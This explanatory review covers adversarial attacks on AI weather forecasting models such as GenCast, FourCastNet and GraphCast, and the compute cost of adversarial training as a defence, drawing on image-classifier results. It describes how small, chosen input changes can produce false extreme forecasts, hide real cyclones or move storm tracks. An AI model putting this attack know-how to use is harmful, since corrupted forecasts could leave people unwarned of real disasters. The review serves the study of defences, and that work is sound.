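# Adversarial training for large scientific forecasting models: cost, accuracy and cheaper alternatives

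## What are large forecasting models, and what is adversarial training?

A large forecasting model is a neural network that takes in the current state of a physical system and predicts its state some hours later. The best-known ones forecast global weather. Until a few years ago, these forecasts came from numerical weather prediction (NWP), in which a supercomputer solves the physical equations of the atmosphere. Developers train the neural networks on decades of past weather instead, and the networks don't solve those equations. The newest ones equal or beat the leading physics-based models on most variables, according to Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for the European Union's Destination Earth programme.

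Adversarial training makes a neural network more resistant to deliberately misleading inputs. The developer alters each training example in the way that hurts the network most, within a set limit, and then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. This is the standard defence for networks that classify images. Weather models may need a defence too, since published attacks have made them produce false forecasts. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) devised one of those attacks in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. They thought adversarial training would probably be too expensive for such models or too damaging to their performance, and left the question to future work.

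### From observations to a forecast

A forecast starts with measurements from land stations, buoys, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites, with satellites supplying nearly 90% of the data. Almost none of these measurements fall exactly on a point of the regular grid that a model needs, and all of them contain some error. Data assimilation turns them into one consistent picture, which meteorologists call the analysis. The weather centre starts with a short forecast made from the previous analysis. It adjusts this forecast step by step so that the result stays close to both the new measurements and the original short forecast. The gap between the analysis and the measurements is called the observation error, and the gap between the analysis and the short forecast is called the background error. The centre gives more weight to the sources it trusts more. If the short forecast puts a town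 at 18 °C, a thermometer there reads 20 °C, and the centre considers the two equally reliable, the analysis puts the town at 19 °C.

GenCast, a Google model that Imgrund and colleagues chose as their target, can work on a one-degree grid, which has 65,160 points (181 latitudes by 360 longitudes). An analysis on this grid describes the state of the atmosphere with more than 5 million values, or over 75 per point. These are quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity, many of them given at multiple heights. GenCast takes two successive states as input, so its input has over 10 million values. Many other models use a quarter-degree grid, which has about sixteen times as many points.

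The network advances this state by one fixed step, which is 12 hours in GenCast. It then takes its own output as the next input and repeats until the forecast ends, a process called a rollout. A 15-day forecast in six-hour steps applies the same network 60 times. The rollout uses no new measurements after the first step, so an error in the analysis, whether natural or deliberately introduced, can grow throughout. Weather centres therefore run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts made with slightly different starting states, different random draws or different models, and use the spread among them to measure uncertainty.

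Developers need a long record of analyses to train the network. Nearly all of them use ERA5, a reanalysis that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by assimilating old observations again with a single version of its physics-based system. ERA5 provides an estimate of the state of the global atmosphere for each hour. *Kunyu* (Ni, 2023), which describes a weather model of the same name, points out that ERA5 may carry over biases from the physics-based model behind it, and that its estimate for a given hour may draw on information from later hours. When a network is trained on ERA5, both its input and the target it learns to match are therefore estimates.

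### One forecast or many

GraphCast (from Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (from Huawei) and FourCastNet (from the chip-maker NVIDIA) each output a single forecast, which is always the same for the same input. A timeline from EU Space (2026) places all three in 2022, at quarter-degree resolution. GraphCast passes information along the edges of a graph, Pangu-Weather uses a transformer of the kind built for images, and FourCastNet relies on Fourier transforms. Developers train all three in much the same way. They feed in a state from ERA5, compare the network's output with the ERA5 state at the time being forecast, and adjust the weights to shrink the difference, usually the squared difference. GraphCast's developers also did this over several steps of rollout, so that the network was trained with its own output as input.

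Training this way is known to blur forecasts, because the forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes. If a storm could pass either north or south of a city, the lowest expected error comes from predicting a weak storm smeared across both paths, which matches neither outcome. Ni found this blurring in the published forecasts of all these models, and it worsened as the rollout grew longer.

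GenCast is a diffusion model that produces many forecasts, each of them sharp. In training, the network receives the two latest states and a noisy version of the next one, and the developer adjusts it to recover the clean version in one step. To make a forecast, GenCast starts from pure noise and removes it over 40 small steps. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, and a batch of these forms an ensemble. Calculating how the weights or the input affect the result through all 40 steps, and then through every step of a rollout, takes an impractical amount of computation. GenCast's training avoids this calculation by handling one denoising step at a time.

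ECMWF trains its ensemble model on a score for the whole set of forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). In its basic form, the CRPS is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the forecasts. Subtracting the second term keeps the forecasts from all converging on one answer. Such a model needs only one call to the network per forecast step, and ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes it as potentially needing orders of magnitude less compute to run than diffusion. The same article names newer models from NVIDIA and Google DeepMind that have adopted this kind of training. The best-documented attack was on GenCast, which uses diffusion, a design that parts of the field have already moved away from. An estimate of the compute needed to defend GenCast may therefore not hold for models trained on the CRPS.

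### The systems in daily use

ECMWF (2026) announced on 12 May that version 2 of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) had gone live beside its physics-based system. AIFS Single produces one forecast. AIFS ENS produces an ensemble of 50 varied members and one control, four times a day and 15 days ahead. According to the implementation notes (ECMWF, 2026), it was first trained at length on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, then briefly fine-tuned on the analyses that ECMWF produces for its daily forecasts. Also on 12 May, ECMWF stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and Microsoft's Aurora, which it had run only as experiments.

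AIFS still starts every forecast from the physics-based system's analysis, and it is sensitive to how that analysis is produced. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS on analyses from the upgraded physics-based system, errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. This happened without any attack, because an upgrade meant to improve the analyses had changed their character. Fine-tuning on the new analyses removed most of the increase in error.

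The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has three such systems: AIGFS, AIGEFS and HGEFS. AIGFS gives a single forecast. NOAA built it by fine-tuning GraphCast and put it into service in December 2025, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. The current version dates from 27 July 2026. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) mentions fine-tuning over rollouts of up to 72 hours and a new loss function, partly to reduce blurring. AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 forecasts. HGEFS combines AIGEFS with NOAA's physics-based ensemble, for a total of 62 forecasts. In early tests it did better than either ensemble alone, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). In 2026 the National Hurricane Center added a Google DeepMind model to some of its combined forecasts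 of storm track and intensity, its operations chief says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

None of these agencies has switched off its physics-based models. A National Weather Service official told FedScoop that the agency probably never would (*NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction*).

### Chosen changes to the input

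An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a network's input, chosen to push the output towards a wrong result or a particular result that the attacker wants. Mahendran and colleagues compare the method with training, in which the developer adjusts the weights to reduce the error on fixed data, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data to increase the error. Both use the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the error would respond to a slight change in each weight or input value. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute the gradient directly. It is fair to assume this access for weather models, since ECMWF, for instance, publishes AIFS on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

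A deliberately chosen change to a model's inputs can affect its output far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of equal size, and each input can move up or down by ε. Random moves mostly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of *n*. An attacker who knows the sign of each weight can move every input in the harmful direction, so the effect grows with *n*. With 5 million inputs, the chosen change is over 2,000 times as strong as the typical random one. This figure illustrates the mechanism but can't be applied to GenCast, because real forecasting models are not weighted sums and neighbouring values in an analysis depend on one another. The mechanism does suggest why a model that copes well with ordinary measurement error might still be vulnerable to attack.

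The limit ε is the attack budget. For images, it is usually a cap on how far any pixel may change. A weather state mixes kelvins, metres per second and kilograms of water per kilogram of air, so a single cap makes sense only after dividing each variable by a typical size. Imgrund and colleagues divided by the background error. They required the changes in each variable to average zero across the globe and have a standard deviation of at most ε, rather than capping each change. A few grid points can therefore change a lot if most change very little. Results obtained under different rules are not comparable, even if they use the same ε.

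### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss *L* measures how far the network's output *f*(*x*) lies from the correct answer *y*. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the average *worst* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

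In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that does the most harm for a given example and set of weights. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights that keep this worst-case harm small on average over the training data. The most harmful perturbation changes each time the weights change, so the developer cannot compute a set of perturbations in advance and reuse it.

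For a large network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent. It starts from no perturbation, or a small random one, and repeats one update:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_k),\,y\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which each input value should move to raise the loss. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then brings any change that exceeds the budget back within it. For example, with a cap of 0.10 and a step of 0.03, a value whose gradient keeps the same sign will have moved by 0.09 after three steps. The fourth step would bring the change to 0.12, so the projection returns it to 0.10. Despite its name, the procedure raises the loss here. An attacker who wants one particular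 false forecast would instead use the distance to that forecast as the loss and lower it. Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast with a 50-step variant of this search, using their own projection and a shortened stand-in for the 40-step denoising.

In adversarial training, the developer runs the search on every batch of data, then updates the weights using the perturbed inputs and the original answers. Each attack step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, which is why people worry about how much computation the method takes. The search may not find the most harmful perturbation, so a network can withstand the search its developer used but fail against a more thorough one.

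The formula assumes that the answer *y* stays the same when the input changes. This is harmless for a picture of a cat, which still shows a cat after its pixels are slightly altered, but it is less safe for the atmosphere. Mahendran and colleagues warn that small differences in the starting state often should lead to very different weather, and they would use adversarial examples only where a model reacts strongly and the real atmosphere would not. Their white paper calls the method "adversarial regularization", one of several names for it.

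### The other "adversarial training"

Weather researchers also use the term for something else entirely. Ni trained Kunyu "adversarially" to cure the blurring that comes from squared error. The method pits two networks against each other. The generator makes the forecast. The discriminator receives two successive weather states and outputs the probability that they come from ERA5 and not from the generator. The generator's loss then has two parts,

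$$L_G = L_{\text{MSE}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{adv}},$$

where the first is a modified squared error and the second is small when the discriminator mistakes the forecast for real weather. Once this phase began, Ni updated the discriminator four times for every update of the generator. The forecasts came out visibly sharper.

Both methods are called adversarial because they set a minimiser against a maximiser. In Kunyu, the maximiser is a second network that scores the output, and nobody tampers with the input. There is no reason to expect this kind of training to protect a model from attack, because a forecast can look realistic and still be the one an attacker wanted.

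This confusion can mislead anyone who searches the literature for evidence on how much computing adversarial training takes and how it affects accuracy. Kunyu, a global weather model, took three to four weeks to train on eight graphics processors, while a version without the discriminator took eight days. Kunyu also scored somewhat worse on the usual error measures. Its discriminator was there to sharpen the forecasts, so these figures don't show how adversarial training used as a defence would affect training time or accuracy.

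## How far can small, chosen changes mislead a forecasting model?

In experiments, small changes to a model's input have added a hurricane-strength wind to a two-day forecast for a city where no storm was coming. The evidence comes from four studies that three research groups published in 2025. The groups attacked different models, set different limits on the attacker and scored success in different ways, so their results can't be used to rank the models. All four studies assumed the attacker has the forecasting model's weights.

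### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with control of a single satellite. Their attacker is a state or a similarly well-resourced group, perhaps the satellite's own operator, that wants to cause a particular false forecast for a region it chooses. Global forecasts use satellites from many countries. Their count includes 49 from US agencies, 14 from European agencies and 3 from China.

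They first had to decide how much noise one satellite could add without standing out. About 100 weather satellites contribute to ECMWF's data assimilation, so on average each accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. They capped the added noise at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which should be a cautious limit because observation error is usually larger than background error. They estimated the background error by running GenCast forward one step and comparing the result with ERA5.

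For the main test, they randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and gave each a random date in 2022. At each place, they tried to raise the wind, temperature and rainfall forecast for two days after the altered analysis. Because GenCast's forecasts vary with the starting noise, they took the median of five forecasts.

| Variable | Average rise at the 0.25% cap | Noise needed for an extreme forecast |
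|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, averaged over 12 hours | 30.7 m/s | about 0.08% |
| Temperature | 24.6 °C | about 0.08% |
| Rain in 12 hours | 221 mm | under 0.05% |

Imgrund and colleagues set a strict threshold for "extreme". For each grid point and year, they found the largest departure from the normal value for the date. They took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima and averaged it over the globe, so the threshold is the same in every city. The rises at the cap far exceed this threshold. A 12-hour average of 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) is comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane, and a forecaster who saw the temperature jump by 24.6 °C would probably suspect a fault. An attacker who wanted people to believe the forecast would aim for a smaller rise, which would need less noise.

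Misleading the model about places far from the equator required somewhat more noise, though still less than the cap. Imgrund and colleagues suspect this is because the points of the latitude-longitude grid are closer together towards the poles.

The quality of the attack made a large difference. The researchers also tried two older attacks on diffusion models, one built for image generators and one for robot control. Neither produced extreme wind or rain within the noise cap, and only the robot-control attack produced extreme heat. Without its two main refinements, the researchers' own attack kept 56% of its effect on wind, 63% on temperature and 18% on rain. GenCast would have looked fairly robust if they had tested only the older attacks, and a better attack than theirs might need even less noise.

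### How small the changes were

The abstract of the GenCast study describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. The attack makes a very small change across the whole global grid, and the percentage refers to the size of that change, not the share of measurements altered.

There is also some doubt about what the 0.25% refers to. Read plainly, it means that the added noise ε is 0.0025 times the background error σ. But Imgrund and colleagues also write of an "increase in noise", and independent sources of noise add as squares. If the *total* noise grows by 0.25%, then

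$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}=1.0025\,\sigma \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon\approx 0.07\,\sigma,$$

which is 28 times as large. With a background error of 1 °C, the typical change would be 0.07 °C instead of 0.0025 °C.

Their detection test suggests that the larger figure is correct. The test checks for excess variance across the 5 million values of an analysis, where chance alone moves the estimated variance by about 0.06%. Noise of 0.0025σ would raise the variance by only 0.0006%, too little for the test to detect. Yet they calculated that the test would catch the older attacks over 95% of the time for wind and rain, where those attacks needed more noise than the cap allows. That makes sense if the cap corresponds to noise of about 0.07σ, which raises the variance by 0.5%. The change is still small compared with the ordinary error in an analysis, but anyone using the same cap in adversarial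 training would need to know which figure is meant.

### Hiding real storms and heat

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to remove three historical disasters from the forecast. They altered the analysis two and a half days before each one peaked, using noise of up to 0.25%.

Cyclone Amphan brought floods to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. GenCast correctly forecast that the storm would strengthen and bring heavy rain when it started from the unaltered analysis, but it forecast no rain in the target region when it started from the altered one. The intermediate steps of the altered forecast also looked like plausible weather, with the storm dropping its rain over the ocean and weakening before it reached land.

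For the European heat wave of 2006, the researchers chose changes meant to lower the forecast temperatures only in the eastern part of the affected area. The heat also disappeared from the forecast for neighbouring areas. Some temperatures were implausibly low, at 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea at the height of a record-breaking summer heat wave. The researchers note that an attacker could avoid such implausible values by aiming for a specific temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

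For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they asked for weaker wind at the true landfall site near New Orleans and stronger wind at another site, and the forecast track moved to the new site. They had asked only for changes in wind, but the point of lowest sea-level pressure, which they used to trace the track, moved too. The storm had therefore moved as a whole, and this consistency might get the false forecast past someone checking whether the output looks like real weather.

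Hiding a real storm is probably worse than inventing a false one, because people who get no warning don't evacuate. But the evidence for hiding events is weaker. It consists of maps of three well-known events, which can't give a success rate as tests at 100 randomly drawn places can.

### Attacks on FourCastNet

FourCastNet, which has a simpler design than the diffusion model GenCast, can also be misled. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered its inputs to try to make its 24-hour forecast look like the weather 120 hours ahead. With no limits on the attacker, the forecast temperature map ended up closer to the 120-hour target than to the true temperatures at 24 hours. Altering only one of the 20 input variables, the temperature two metres above the ground, worked about as well.

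The researchers then confined the changes to a patch over South America. The forecast changed only there, but the temperatures inside the patch did not match the target. They suspect that the network dilutes a local change by mixing in values from surrounding areas. All these results are maps, apparently from a single starting state, with no table of forecast errors. The maps show that the attack can work on FourCastNet, but not how reliably.

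The claim that the changes were tiny is also weaker than it looks. Arif and colleagues compared them with random noise that FourCastNet is known to tolerate, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 in scaled units. The total size of the change was 0.565 times that of the noise when they altered temperature everywhere and 0.105 times when they altered it only over South America. But the noise alters all 20 variables at every grid point, while the attack alters only temperature, and in the South American case at only about 6% of the points. Among the values the attack altered, the typical change was about 0.76 for the global version and 0.59 for the regional one, or roughly 2.5 and 2 times the noise's standard deviation.

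These figures can be converted to degrees if we assume that one unit is the usual standard deviation of global surface temperature, which is 21 °C in the ERA5 data that Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) used for *FABLE*. The altered temperatures would then have moved by well over 10 °C, which would be hard to miss on a weather map. The experiment is better evidence that an attacker can get a chosen forecast from FourCastNet by changing its input than that the attacker could do so unnoticed.

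### Changing one place and nothing else

Deng and colleagues study a harder attack, which must change the forecast at one place and time, leave the rest of the map unchanged, and keep the altered input close to the original. Their method, FABLE, splits the input into broad patterns and fine detail and puts most of the change into the fine detail. This way, it can preserve the similarity between neighbouring places and between successive hours.

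They attacked two models. One was CLCRN, a regional network they trained on daily weather for 1,320 grid points in North America. The other was a much reduced version of FourCastNet that forecast one variable at a time on a 5.625-degree grid with 2,048 points, about one five-hundredth as many as the full model has.

For temperature, the researchers aimed for forecasts 9 to 10 °C too high or too low, about five times the small FourCastNet's ordinary error of 1.8 °C. They tried 3,000 such targets and compared FABLE with several rivals, including ALA and TAAOWPF, which others had devised to attack renewable-energy and wind-power forecasts. Lower is better for the attacker in every column below. The errors are totals in scaled units, and the last column is an average per input value.

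| Attack on the small FourCastNet | Error at the target | Error elsewhere | Average change to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 3.0 | 21.6 | 0.009 |
| ALA | 0.6 | 14.5 | 0.021 |
| TAAOWPF | 0.7 | 36.6 | 0.021 |
| Random noise | 37.6 | 6,237 | 0.171 |

FABLE's total of 3.0 covers nine grid cells over 12 time steps, so the forecast missed the attacker's target by about 0.6 °C per value, after an average input change of about 0.2 °C. This is much stronger evidence of a well-hidden attack than the South American experiment gives, although it comes from a far smaller model. Deng and colleagues say FABLE disturbs the rest of the map less than its rivals do. That is true against ALA on their other three data sets, but on this one ALA did better on both kinds of error. FABLE's clear advantage here was a smaller change to the input, less than half the size of ALA's.

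For rainfall, however, FABLE did no better than random noise on CLCRN. Its error at the target was 69.4, compared with 69.0 for noise, and the best of the other attacks reached 63.0. In the GenCast study, rain was the easiest variable to manipulate. This difference may come from the targets rather than the models. Deng and colleagues drew their false rainfall targets from the range between the 95th percentile and the highest value on record, and CLCRN may never forecast amounts near the top of that range. Imgrund and colleagues instead pushed the forecast rainfall as high as it would go.

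Deng and colleagues also criticise earlier attacks, including the one on GenCast, for confining their changes to a patch, which can leave visible edges. The GenCast attack altered the whole globe, but the criticism does fit the South American experiment, where Arif and colleagues needed an extra smoothness penalty to blur the edges.

They suggest that developers could make the model more robust by adding FABLE's altered inputs, paired with the model's true forecasts, to the training data. That would be a form of adversarial training, but they did not try it.

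### Moving a cyclone's track

People preparing for a hurricane rely more on its predicted track than on maps of pressure and wind, so Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) targeted the track in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*. They used GraphCast to produce forecasts and a separate program, TempestExtremes, to find storms in them with expert-written rules. TempestExtremes looks for points of low sea-level pressure with a warm core and joins them into a track if they meet further conditions, such as a minimum wind speed.

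Rules like these provide no gradient for an attacker to follow, so Deng and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the program. Storm centres occupy less than 0.01% of the map at any moment, and a network trained on them in a standard way reported false storms all over the world. They therefore trained their network to recognise a wider area around each centre.

In Cyc-Attack, the attacker alters GraphCast's finished forecast before the storm-tracking program reads it. One example diverts the ten-day track of Hurricane Maria towards a region with many oil refineries, which might let an attacker profit from the disturbance in energy markets. Cyc-Attack matched the chosen tracks more often than conventional attacks and produced fewer false alarms, and its changes were harder to detect.

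Adversarial training of GraphCast would do nothing against this attack, because GraphCast's input is clean, its forecast is right, and the attacker already has access to files inside the forecasting system. The study's follow-up experiment is more relevant to adversarial training. It used the altered forecast to guide the search for a change to GraphCast's input that would lead to the same false track. The input attack requires GraphCast's weights but not knowledge of how the tracking program works, so keeping that program secret would offer limited protection.

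### Could anyone do this to a working forecast?

In February 2026, Mahendran and colleagues regarded attacks of this kind as still theoretical. Imgrund and colleagues had anticipated this objection, conceding that their attack might look purely theoretical because it alters the finished analysis, whereas a real attacker could only alter measurements before data assimilation. They reply that they allowed the attacker only small noise that averages out to zero, and less of it than one satellite's share. Satellites in polar orbit also pass over every grid point about twice a day, so an attacker who controlled one could reach the whole globe. They think statistical post-processing is unlikely to help because it would start from an already corrupted forecast.

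This reply addresses the size of the change better than its shape. The harmful change is an exact pattern across all the variables in the analysis. A single satellite may not measure all of them, and data from every other source would move the analysis back towards the truth. Imgrund and colleagues did not run a data assimilation system, so it remains unknown whether any set of false satellite readings would produce the required pattern in the analysis. They point out that this obstacle may not last, because developers are building models that forecast directly from raw measurements. An attacker could then compute the gradient for each measurement directly.

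Access to the weights is a smaller obstacle at present, because many of the leading models are public. Without the weights, an attacker would have to learn from the model's responses. Even 1,000 trials, which is very few for such an attack, would take 500 days on a model that runs once every 12 hours. Building a copy of the model from published forecasts would also be slow, because the attacker can't choose the inputs. It might be more practical to compute the attack on a public model such as GraphCast and use it on a close relative such as NOAA's AIGFS. Deng and colleagues' FABLE study leaves the question of whether attacks carry over between models to future work.

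Timing makes the attack harder still. The attacker has to prepare the change before the weather centre has produced the analysis it is meant to corrupt. In the conference version of their paper, Imgrund and colleagues suggest working from a forecast of that analysis, but they give no figures for how much this would weaken the attack. At ECMWF's four runs a day, the centre would also issue about eight more forecasts in the two days before the false event, and the attacker would have to corrupt enough of them to keep the event in the forecast until people acted on it. Imgrund and colleagues argue that this could help the attacker, because each analysis builds on the last, so a series of smaller changes might add up and be harder to notice. But each new analysis also brings in fresh measurements from all the untouched sources, which would counteract the attacker's changes. Their experiments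 altered the input to a single forecast, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

Mahendran and colleagues therefore have the better case about the full sequence from a hijacked satellite to a false public warning, because the GenCast study tested only one step in it. Their objection doesn't undermine the result for that step, which is that GenCast's forecast can change greatly when its input changes very little. Adversarial training would aim to reduce this sensitivity. The experiments can't show how much of the sensitivity is a fault in GenCast, because Imgrund and colleagues did not run the same altered analyses through a physics-based model, which might have shown some of the same change.

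Their own conclusion was that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data sources.

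## What did adversarial training achieve for image classifiers, and at what price?

Adversarial training partly protects image classifiers against attack. On the most widely used test, the best adversarially trained network classifies about 74% of attacked images correctly, while an ordinary network gets none right. Researchers have also cut the computation required from many times that of ordinary training to about double, though usually with weaker protection. The method has no comparable track record on large forecasting models, so any estimate of its effect on them has to start from the image results.

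### The first results

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training against the worst case in the min-max form given earlier, with projected gradient descent as the attack. Their hardest test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as horses, ships and trucks. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker could change each value by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. Researchers write this cap as 8/255.

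With ordinary training, the network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. When Mądry and colleagues trained the same design with seven attack steps on every batch, that figure fell to 87.3%, but the network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, later measured 0% for an ordinarily trained network under a 20-step attack.

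The 45.8% figure would mean little if the 20-step search had missed much more harmful perturbations. To check, Mądry and colleagues took several images and restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but all were about equally harmful. The researchers concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients was unlikely to find anything much worse. A tougher set of attacks has since lowered the figure only to about 44%, so they were roughly right. In the experiments on GenCast, by contrast, the choice of search method made a large difference, so a developer can't assume that a short search would come close to the worst case for a weather model.

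Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks performed well after ordinary training. Larger networks did better on both clean and attacked images. A developer may therefore need a larger network as well as the extra computation for the attack steps.

Attackers who lacked the defended network's weights did much worse. When they computed perturbations on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, the defended network was still 86.0% accurate, almost as accurate as on clean images. If this carried over to forecasting, adversarial training would help most against attackers who compute an attack on a public model and use it on a related private one.

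### Why K attack steps cost about K+1 times as much

An ordinary weight update takes one forward and one backward pass, as does each attack step. Training with *K* attack steps before every update therefore takes about *K* + 1 times as much computation. According to Shafahi and colleagues, earlier researchers who trained with 10 steps on ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, needed 11 times the ordinary computation. Another group used 30 steps and needed 31 times the ordinary computation and 128 graphics processors.

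The rule slightly overstates the minimum. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the arithmetic operations. If a forward pass costs 1 unit, a full backward pass costs about 2, because it calculates gradients for both the weights and the values passing through the network. An attack step doesn't need the gradients for the weights, so its backward pass costs only 1. The ratio of adversarial to ordinary training is then

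$$\frac{2K+3}{3},$$

which gives 5.7 for seven steps, where the simpler rule gives 8. Bartoldson and colleagues used 10 steps and a more elaborate loss, which compares the outputs for the clean and the altered image. Their training cost 9 times as much per update as ordinary training.

Measured times have been closer to the simpler rule. Shafahi and colleagues took 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for training with seven attack steps, a ratio of 6.9. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) took 25 seconds to pass through the data once with one attack step and 105 seconds with seven. That ratio is 4.1, while *K* + 1 predicts 4 and the count of operations predicts 3.4. Their software may have calculated weight gradients that the attack didn't use, which would be worth avoiding in a very large model.

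### Reusing one backward pass

A single backward pass can provide gradients for both the weights and the input with almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues used this fact in a method they called "free" adversarial training, which updates both the weights and the perturbation on each backward pass. One pass gives only one attack step, so they train on the same batch *m* times in a row, and the perturbation grows more harmful with each repeat. To keep the total computation constant, they divide the number of epochs by *m*. The last perturbation from one batch is the starting point for the next.

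With eight repeats on CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes, almost the same time as ordinary training. Compared with seven-step training, robust accuracy under a 100-step attack was slightly higher (46.2% versus 45.3%), and clean accuracy was about one percentage point lower. On ImageNet, the method trained a robust network in about two days on four graphics processors. With perturbations capped at 2/255, the network's robust accuracy was 43.4%, compared with almost zero for an ordinary network. But its clean accuracy was 64.4%, down from 76.0% for the ordinary network, a larger loss than on CIFAR-10.

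The free method also saves less training time than it first appears to. At a cap of 4/255 on ImageNet, it reached 31.8% robust accuracy, while conventional training with two attack steps reached 36.3%. Conventional training was also 4 points more accurate on clean images, but took about 3.5 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed the gap by using the free method on a network with three times as many layers, but this network took 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller one, which removed most of the saving. The larger network also needs more computation every time someone uses it.

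The method has stayed in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) relies on it for all its adversarially trained models.

### Training with a single attack step

The form of adversarial training that needs the least compute uses one large attack step per update. Researchers had long dismissed it, and Mądry and colleagues found that at larger caps it gave no protection against multi-step attacks. Wong and colleagues got it to work with a small change. They start from a random perturbation within the cap, ε, rather than from the unaltered image, take one step slightly larger than ε, and cut back anything that exceeds the cap. A pass through the data takes about twice as much compute as in ordinary training.

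Wong and colleagues used single-step training to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes, whereas the original code of Mądry and colleagues took over 80 hours on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from using a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which together allowed training with far fewer passes. With the same changes, seven-step training reached 45% in 17 minutes. The single step therefore made training 2.8 times faster, and a developer who already trains efficiently shouldn't expect a larger gain from it.

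Seven-step training also gave better protection when Wong and colleagues trained for longer, reaching 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, compared with 46.1% in 12 minutes for the best single-step network. On ImageNet, with perturbations capped at 2/255, single-step training matched the robustness of the free method in less than a quarter of the time, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

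### Catastrophic overfitting

In single-step training, robust accuracy against a multi-step attack can suddenly fall to zero partway through, often with no warning in the other results. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In their experiments, clean accuracy did not reveal the failure. A network trained with attacks that started from the unaltered image had 85.2% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one trained with attacks that started from random perturbations had 85.3% and 44.0%.

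A single-step attack can miss harmful perturbations because it assumes the loss is linear. It measures the slope at one point and moves as far uphill as the perturbation budget allows. If the loss curves along the way, the step can pass over a harmful perturbation and end at a harmless one. Training then favors weights that make the loss curve this way, so the network withstands the single-step attack without becoming robust.

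Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because it gives the network a greater variety of perturbations, including some in which a pixel moves by less than the cap. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects this explanation. It argues that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the straight-line approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. A later result in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) fits this second explanation, because halving the step to 4/255 avoided the collapse without a random start.

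It also suggests that the random start should stop working as the budget grows, and it did. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that, at a budget of 16/255, single-step training with a random start gave 22.2% robust accuracy, while ten-step training gave 30.7%. The safe budget for a weather model would depend on how sharply its loss curves, which the image results cannot show.

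Several remedies exist, each with its own cost:

- The developer can run a multi-step attack on a small batch from time to time and stop training when robustness collapses. Wong and colleagues recovered about 39% robust accuracy in this way, but because training had ended early, clean accuracy was only 71%.
- A smaller attack step avoids the collapse but also produces weaker attacks to train on.
- An extra term in the loss can keep the single-step attack strong. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) describes one such term from earlier work.
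- The attack can start from a perturbation saved earlier in training, which brings a single step closer to the worst case. The saved perturbations take up memory, and keeping one for every example would double the size of the data set.

The problem is still open. *SORA* (2026) compares against plain single-step training because that method is known to collapse, and anyone proposing a new method has to show that theirs does not.

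### The record in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares published classifiers more fairly by testing them all with the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10 at a cap of 8/255, with the compute per update taken from the studies above.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Cost per update, relative to ordinary training |
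|---|---|---|---|
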